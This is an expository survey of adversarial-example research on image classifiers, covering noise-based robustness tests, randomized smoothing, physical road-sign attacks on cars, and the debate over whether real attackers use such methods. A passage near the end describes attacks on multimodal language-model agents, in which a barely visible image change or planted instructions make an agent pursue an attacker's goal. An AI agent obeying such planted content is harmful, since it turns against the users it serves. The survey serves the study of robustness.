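Counting a classifier's errors on noisy images is much easier than finding the nearest adversarial example, because it requires no search. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the errors noise occasionally produces and the adversarial examples close to an image belong to the same region of pixel space. The error rate in noise therefore indicates how far the image is from the nearest adversarial example.

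### From an error rate to a distance

Take an image with d pixel values, at a distance r from a flat decision boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. As in the square-root law of 2016, only the part of the noise that points along the shortest route to the boundary matters. This part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however large d is. The noisy copy crosses the boundary when that number exceeds r. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The error rate μ is then Φ(−r/σ), and solving for r gives

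r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes r positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below 50%.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise typically has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, which is 167 times the distance to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.5, or 24 times the distance. With only three pixel values, the noise would typically be 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the boundary. The formula restates the square-root law, using an error rate instead of the distance along a random line.

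### How well the formula fits real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to look for the nearest error within an L2 distance of 1. For most images, the relationship between the two measurements was close to what the formula predicts. The formula fit worst for a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, whose boundaries were farther away than its errors in noise implied.

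"Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" (Ford et al., 2019) concludes that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as a network's error rate on noisy images would predict, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped decision boundary. But the distances were measured with projected gradient descent (PGD), which can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

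For one CIFAR-10 image, the error rate was about 1.7% at σ = 0.05, which puts the boundary 0.11 away. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network misclassified. The copies were typically 2.8 from the original, but their average was only 0.33 away and was also misclassified. Averaging cancels most of the noise parallel to the boundary and keeps the part that moved each copy across it, so each random error contains a small component in an adversarial direction.

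The formula worked less well for an ImageNet photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", from which the formula estimates a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class. An attack aimed at the same class succeeded at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong class, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class gives no lower limit on the distance to another.

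### A theorem about noisy images

The formula for the original image assumes a flat boundary. A related theorem about its noisy copies holds for an error region of any shape. If a share μ of the copies are errors, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the share within a distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

When ε is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the bound becomes Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same distance as before. The median distance is exactly this for a flat boundary and no greater for any other shape.

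The theorem gives no such guarantee for the original image. For example, a classifier of 224 by 224 colour images could be right about every image within a distance of 38.96 from one photograph and wrong about every image farther away. With σ = 0.1, the noise is 38.80 long on average and its length hardly varies, so the classifier gets about 1% of noisy copies wrong. A typical copy is 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the photograph is 38.96 from one. We know only from the measurements that real networks don't behave like this.

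Earlier bounds of this kind, including the one in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), concerned simple artificial data. Ford and colleagues applied theirs to real networks. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy to estimate its distance from the nearest error. For all five networks they tested, the median distance was already close to the maximum the theorem allows. Such a network can become more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors on them, and the required error rates soon become tiny. With σ = 0.6, keeping the nearest error at least 5 away requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

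### Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

If errors on noisy images and adversarial examples come from the same region, training against one should also reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training each increased both the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its decision boundary. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

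The 2014 control experiments had found almost no benefit from noise training, but they counted errors at a single large perturbation size, where a modest increase in distance may not show up.

The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of damaged test images, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | All kinds of damage | Speckle noise | Fog | Reduced contrast |
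|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 62.8% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under speckle noise by 19 points, although the network had trained on computed perturbations instead of random ones. Adversarial training and training on random noise both lowered accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, so the link between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruption doesn't hold for every kind of corruption.

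Training with noise also leaves some errors on noisy images. A network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

"Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" (2019) suggests using noise to check new defences, because gradient masking can't affect a test that never computes a gradient. Several defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, so the test would have given an early warning that they were weak.

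But a defence that does poorly in noise can still be real. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD withstands small perturbations, yet in noise of σ = 0.3 it is 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The PGD-trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which undoes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

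### Nearby errors that noise does not find

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied the opposite situation, in which a classifier seems stable under large random noise but has adversarial examples close by. Their first theorem concerns a flat boundary at distance r and noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The probability that a noisy copy crosses the boundary is at most

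½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise five times as long as the shortest route, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. It shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows.

Sutton and colleagues built a model in which almost every point can be misclassified after a small move along the gradient, yet withstands much larger random noise. Two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, with the centres, for example, 0.1 apart. In three dimensions the balls would overlap almost completely, and no classifier could do much better than guess. In 150,528 dimensions, concentration of measure puts nearly all of each ball's volume within 0.01 of a flat slice through its centre, at right angles to the line joining the two centres. A flat boundary halfway between the centres therefore classifies almost every point correctly, and almost every point is about 0.05 from it. Random noise of length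 2.5, which is 50 times that distance, changes the prediction about three times in 10 trillion. But a single gradient gives the direct route across the boundary, and the same short move works for nearly every point in the class. They also prove more general versions of this result, in which the boundary can be curved and the data can follow any distribution.

Suppose instead that each class fills half a ball and the two halves meet along their flat faces, which form the boundary between the classes. Points still concentrate near the flat face as the number of dimensions grows, but no gap separates them from the boundary. Noise of length 1 then changes the prediction for about a quarter of the points, however many dimensions there are. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss adversarial examples because of the gap (the margin) between typical points and the boundary.

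They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two classes and also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. The attack computed one gradient and tried 256 step lengths along it, up to an L2 length of 5. For each image on which it succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the shortest successful step. The table gives the share of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. A dash means they did not run the test.

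| Test images | Attack succeeded | Noise up to 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

On the great majority of images, all 2,000 samples of random noise failed to change the classifier's prediction, even though each was five times as long as the attack. On ImageNet, whose images have the most pixel values, even noise ten times as long as the attack usually failed.

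A flat boundary at the distance of the attack would produce an error on only about three images in 100,000, far below the 40.6% for CIFAR-10. Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack overestimated the distance to them, which is likely when an attack uses a single gradient. The formula from 2019 provides a check on Sutton and colleagues' own examples. For a photograph of a cat, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 caused an error. If the boundary is flat, that error rate implies it is only 0.61 away. For an aeroplane, the attack needed a length of 0.39, and four errors in 2,000 imply a distance of about 0.20. In these two cases, the noise test may have estimated the distance better than the attack did.

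Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images. With uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, successful attacks became shorter on average in all nine pairs of classes they reported. Much stronger noise lengthened the average attack but greatly reduced accuracy. They suspect that some of this lengthening is only apparent, because they attack only images that the network classifies correctly, and a less accurate network misclassifies the images closest to the boundary first. Their results are less encouraging than those of Ford and colleagues, but the two studies used different networks, attacks and measures.

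### Why both results hold

Ford and colleagues infer from an observable error rate that the boundary is near, while Sutton and colleagues show that the boundary can be near even when the error rate is too low to observe. The same formula describes both cases. On CIFAR-10, a 1% error rate requires noise 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, but Sutton and colleagues used noise only up to ten times that distance. At ten times, a flat boundary would cause one error in 67 million noisy copies on CIFAR-10, and fewer than one in 10³²⁸ on a 224 by 224 colour image.

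A noise test without any errors still provides some information. If a classifier gets all of N noisy copies right, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. For a flat boundary, that gives a minimum distance:

| Noisy copies, all correct | Error rate is below | Boundary is at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3.0σ |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 4.0σ |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 5.0σ |
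| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 5.8σ |

With σ = 0.1, a classifier can label all 2,000 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 image correctly and still have an adversarial example just over 0.3 from the original, even though each noisy copy is about 39 away. Testing half a million times as many copies would not double the guaranteed distance. Increasing the noise helps more, as long as the classifier can still recognise the image.

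### A majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turn this reasoning into a proof of robustness in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They build a smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each, and outputs the most common answer. Earlier work had used this technique, but its guarantees were weaker than necessary.

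With two classes, let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. An attacker who moves the image a distance s changes this probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, for which the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

The vote can't change while this is above one half, so no perturbation shorter than

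R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. If σ = 0.5 and the original classifier gives the winning answer 99% of the time, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could reduce the 99% to 63% at worst, which is still a majority. With more classes, the radius is half of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the second most common answer.

This is the same formula as Ford and colleagues', because p is 1 − μ. They had to assume a nearly flat boundary, but here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the original classifier may still have adversarial examples at distances well below R.

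Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on p, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the original classifier, this took 110 seconds per image. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the winning class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

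Using more noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. These were the ImageNet results in 2019, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | σ | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

An L2 change of 1 is enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by eight units each. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in the max norm allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

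Prediction takes less computation without a certificate. With 100 noisy copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per image, but the smoothed classifier returned no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can also prevent an answer by choosing a perturbation that makes the vote nearly tie.

The size of the certificate depends on accuracy in noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained the original classifier on noisy images.

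Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples to find even one error. This is a serious problem for methods that search for adversarial examples at random. Smoothing only has to show that errors are rare, not find them, and it changes the classifier so that rare errors are harmless. It still has a milder form of the same problem, because the certified radius grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies.

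### The probability of failure

Another line of research treats a low error rate under random perturbation as the goal. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier gives the correct answer after a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution within a stated size limit. If a classifier gets 9,990 of 10,000 perturbed copies of an image right, the estimate is 99.9%. A worst-case test would count the same image as a failure because at least one perturbation causes an error.

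*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark of training methods for this purpose. It covers 229 models with ten architectures, trained with 13 methods on seven image collections. Some of the methods are forms of adversarial training. Others minimise a statistic of the loss over random perturbations, such as its average or the average of its worst few percent. A hybrid method searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other errors and trains on it.

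In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for it, and improved worst-case robustness too. The methods designed for random perturbations gave less protection against attacks, but they kept higher accuracy on clean images, and their performance fell less between training and test images. The hybrid combined the advantages of both groups but took longer to train.

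This asymmetry fits the flat-boundary picture. Moving the boundary away from an image reduces errors in every direction, including random ones, but training on random perturbations does little to move it because most of them are harmless.

Zhang and colleagues consider the probability of failure more relevant to practice than the worst case, because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. This is reasonable when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with electronic noise in a camera, but the acceptable level may have to be very low. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, or 2.6 million a day, a failure probability of one in a million would mean two or three errors daily. The probability is the wrong measure against an attacker, as the model with two balls illustrates.

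Even without an attacker, the usefulness of a random noise test depends on how closely its noise resembles the disturbances a model will meet in use. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise correctly classified 57% of images with severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% on copies of those noisy images saved as JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person.

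## The dispute over why adversarial examples matter, 2016 to 2026

Random noise is a good test when nobody chooses the disturbance, so researchers have needed other reasons to study computed perturbations, and those reasons have changed over time. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what networks had learned and were not thinking about attackers. Within a few years, many researchers gave security as their motive, and critics began to ask who would carry out such attacks. Other researchers defend the subject as a way to measure worst-case performance, as evidence about how networks process images, or as a simple test problem for AI safety.

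### Printed photographs

In the first experiments on neural networks, the attacker fed altered pixel values straight into the classifier. When the image comes from a camera, the attacker can't set pixel values exactly, because lighting, angle and focus change them all and might wipe out a faint perturbation.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs side by side on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used QR codes in the corners to crop each picture automatically. Inception v3 then classified the crops. They held the phone roughly straight but did not carefully control the light, angle or distance. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

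The destruction rate is the share of adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. It counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. If 80 such images fool the network and it classifies 20 of them correctly from the photographs, the destruction rate is 25%. In the experiment, a large fraction of the adversarial images still fooled the network after being photographed, although nobody had adapted them to work through a camera.

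The attackers in the main experiment knew the network's weights. In a separate demonstration, a perturbed picture of a washing machine, printed on paper, fooled a phone app even though they had computed the perturbation using a different model. The experiments showed that small perturbations can still fool a classifier after being photographed, but nobody had a reason to attack the systems tested.

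### Road signs and commercial cars

Road signs were a more serious target. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues published an attack that uses conspicuous stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its speed limit signs were made without access to the car's model and consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

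Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tried three published attacks, designed to hide a sign from the recognition system, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. They computed the stickers on two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the same stickers also fooling the cars.

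Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers drove towards the sign three times for each combination, on a rooftop car park in sunny weather at up to 5 miles an hour. The table compares the results with the transfer rates in the original papers, most of which are for research models rather than cars.

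| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations in which it hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the 2017 stickers) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, and in both the attack worked all three times. That car also reads speed limit signs, but no attack hid one from it. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, even though its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car.

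Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is one major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attack that makes such a car see a false sign therefore has to work only once, while one that hides a real sign has to work whenever the car might detect it.

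If there are ten such moments with independent outcomes, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while one that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time succeeds overall 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memory. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% then succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

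However, memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the road. The one car without it recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The attacks worked either always or never on a given combination, so the 6.67% figure isn't the risk for a typical car. The researchers estimate that their results represent at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

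### What an attacker would want

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, whose co-authors include Goodfellow, made the best-known case against the security motive in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers assumed the same contest. The attacker receives a random image from the test set, may change it by at most a fixed amount in some norm, and wins if the classifier errs. They then looked for real attackers in that position and compared them with attackers who have more freedom:

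| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't arouse suspicion | Getting past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam and malware |
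| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change can help an attacker, for example by providing deniability or delaying discovery. But an attacker who fails with an undetectable change can try a larger one.

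They also examined the scenarios that other papers had used as motivation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in storms, so a car has to be safe without them. A thief who alters a cheque to fool the bank's automatic reader could still be caught by a teller who later compares the image with the transaction. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines would do better to hide the number plate from people as well as from software, since people can review the pictures.

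Another objection is that an attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD in 2017 misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images, compared with 4.8% for the same architecture trained ordinarily. An attacker would need about 8 attempts on average against the robust network and about 21 against the ordinary one.

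Gilmer and colleagues also tested the PGD-trained MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. They ignored the budget and altered only background pixels away from the ink. The digits stayed easy to read, but the network misclassified all of them. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model. This is strong evidence that robustness within a small budget need not protect against an attacker who ignores the budget, although it comes from one network trained on handwritten digits.

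### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but added his own view of the test set attack. He argues that a benchmark's test set represents real conditions no better than a set of attacked images does, because it is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He also thinks that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how many errors there are. For example, the sign step produces only one altered image for each original, so its results fill no volume in pixel space, but for most undefended networks they include an error with very high probability.

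One can turn his argument into a calculation. If a share p of inputs comes from an attacker, a network's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Compared with an ordinarily trained network, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network is 7.9 points less accurate on clean images and about 45.8 points more accurate under attack, where the ordinary network gets almost nothing right. It is the better choice only if the probability of attack, p, is greater than 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* reproduces a similar comparison, in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and another was never the best choice.

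These thresholds assume that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers stay within the budget. A stronger attack would lower robust accuracy and raise the threshold. The threshold might be far lower for a system where one successful attack could be disastrous.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what attackers do, whereas Gilmer and colleagues asked what they need. It concludes that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

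"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of AI systems. It also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A closer look at a few of the rest revealed tricks that have been known for decades.

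Their second case is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter doesn't respond at once, so a spammer may never learn which layer blocked a message, or whether machine learning was involved. This makes it hard to estimate a gradient by sending many slightly different inputs.

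The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries, which researchers usually use to measure the effort an attack takes, leaves out the attacker's time.

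They also surveyed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the cost of human work.

The phishing case is limited as evidence because the 9,000 uncertain pages would not include any from attackers who aim for confident errors, as Biggio and Roli tell testers to assume attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge in their presentation that they have not shown that real attackers compute gradients ("We cannot prove it (yet)"), and they call for forensic methods that could detect adversarial examples after an attack.

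*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world attacks, mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, a successful attack would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real system, but it was unclear who would do so maliciously. The paper recommends managing the risk through the design of the whole system, which is often cheaper than making the model robust.

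*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this argument for software that detects intruders on computer networks, saying there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that intruders can't see a deployed model's weights and can't freely change the features the model measures, because those features constrain one another.

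One reply is that a gradient attack can approximate an attacker who guesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection by assuming that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same procedure as its own attack, but would try random changes and keep the best instead of choosing them with the gradient. On this view, the gradient makes the search more efficient but does not determine whether an evasive file exists. The reply is weaker for images with many pixels, where random guessing is far less efficient.

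### Models that look at images and act

Altered images could now affect a wider range of systems. Some language models work as agents that read web pages and screenshots and act on them, for example by clicking buttons or sending messages. Wu, Shah and colleagues reported in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) that a barely visible change to one picture on a web page could make such an agent pursue a goal chosen by the attacker.

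This is closer to a realistic use of small perturbations than the stop sign, because the person who posts the picture may want human visitors to notice nothing. But the attacker can choose the picture, so it only has to look innocent and doesn't have to match a given original. Attackers also have easier methods. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that most attacks on agents use handwritten instructions planted in the material the agent reads, and that these often work.

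### Law and standards

The European Union has legislated on adversarial examples while the dispute continues. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, described there as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

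According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, a voluntary reference work, classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a model already in use, rather than poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. Neither text settles whether attackers would choose tiny changes, since both cover inputs that attackers alter in other ways.

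### Finding failures without an attacker

Measuring a classifier's worst-case behavior is a reason to compute gradients even if no attacker ever does. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, a single gradient step could change most of the predictions, but an engineer who tested only with noise would have called those predictions stable.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that researchers should measure the worst case among small changes to an image. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network, and by 2018 researchers had found 18 published defences to be weaker than claimed. Gilmer and colleagues would rather train a model on some kinds of change and test it on kinds it was not trained on. This gives a more dependable number, but it tests only a sample of possible changes, so it can miss rare failures.

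The value of the small-budget test outside security also depends on whether robustness to tiny changes carries over to changes that occur in real photographs. Results are mixed. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training made classifiers more robust to noise but less robust to fog and low contrast.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues offered an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They found that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark. This makes the networks more robust to noise and blur, which mainly damage fine detail, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast, which mainly alter the broad patterns.

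Many natural changes are also far outside the budget. Halving the contrast of an image around mid-grey changes a white pixel by 64 brightness steps, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows eight. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change in every common norm. Robustness within the budget doesn't require a model to handle such changes, so any benefit is a side effect of what it learned.

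### Do robust networks see more as people do?

Adversarial examples also interest researchers who compare artificial and biological vision, because these examples show that a network and a person can use an image very differently. If robust networks had to ignore patterns that people can't see, they might rely on the same features as people.

Reznik and colleagues summarise several findings that support this view. Changing an image to alter a robust network's response also tends to affect what people report seeing and how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond. A 2026 study by Prince and colleagues found that robust networks allowed stronger control of neural responses than ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues had earlier made images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people usually agreed with the robust one.

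These results show that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, but not that they place the boundaries between categories in the same place. To test whether they do, Reznik and colleagues made images to which two robust ImageNet networks assigned different labels with high confidence, and asked people to choose between the two labels.

The researchers used four networks and eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, a search adjusted the input to an image generator until one network assigned a high probability to the first class and the other network assigned a high probability to the second. The search needed only the networks' output probabilities, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. Using a generator kept the images from looking like static. The search produced 1,008 images, which sixty participants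 judged online, with ten judgments per image. The researchers later tested 17 more robust networks on the same images.

| What predicted a person's answer | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A network, on images made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images made with the other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| The 17 additional networks, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% |
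| Another participant | 81.3% |
| The majority of the nine other participants | 85.9% |

Ambiguous images do not explain the results in the first row. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four networks agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%.

But the experiment's design guarantees part of this result. The two networks that target an image always give opposite answers, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. Individual networks could still have scored far from 50%. Reznik and colleagues estimated by simulation that a network that matched human judgments would have scored more than 85%. The first row therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the networks it was compared with.

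The 17 additional networks provide better evidence of a general gap, because nobody had used them to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than the participants agreed with one another. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often.

Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories. This fits the earlier findings, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small region around each training image. The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the categories closer to human ones. All 21 networks also used the same budget, 4/255 in the max norm.

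The two results for the original four networks also illustrate the argument for worst-case search. A network's agreement with people looked moderately good on images aimed at other networks, but fell to chance when the search targeted that network itself.

### A simple test problem for AI safety

In a 2019 essay, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, the AI safety researcher Catherine Olsson separated two claims that often appear together. The first is that nobody knows how to build a classifier that reliably ignores tiny changes, which is an unsolved research problem whether or not anyone would exploit it. The second is that somebody has the motive and means to cause harm this way, which needs evidence about attackers. The criticisms by Gilmer and Apruzzese concern only the second claim.

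Adversarial examples matter to AI safety because developers want a system to behave as intended on every input, including those they never tested. Small perturbations are about the simplest version of this problem, because researchers can define the allowed inputs precisely, know the right answer, and count the errors. Any method that made a classifier robust to all changes that preserve an image's content would also have to make it robust to small perturbations, since they are among those changes.

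Rando and colleagues warn that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still fails on one test image in four. They argue that the equivalent problems for language models are harder in almost every respect. A harmful answer has no formal definition, and an attacker may write anything. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so gradient searches work poorly. Automatic attacks beat human attackers on image classifiers, but people still found the strongest attacks on language models when Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025, so surviving an automatic attack is weaker evidence that a language model's defence works.

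Rando and colleagues infer that if researchers cannot solve small, well-defined problems, they have little hope of solving large, vague ones. But slow progress on a test problem could also mean that it was a poor choice. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that a solution to small perturbations would extend to other settings. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimise the test measure directly and don't seem to extend even to other kinds of perturbation. Rando and colleagues also report that others in the field are more hopeful, and think the problems have become harder because researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real ones.

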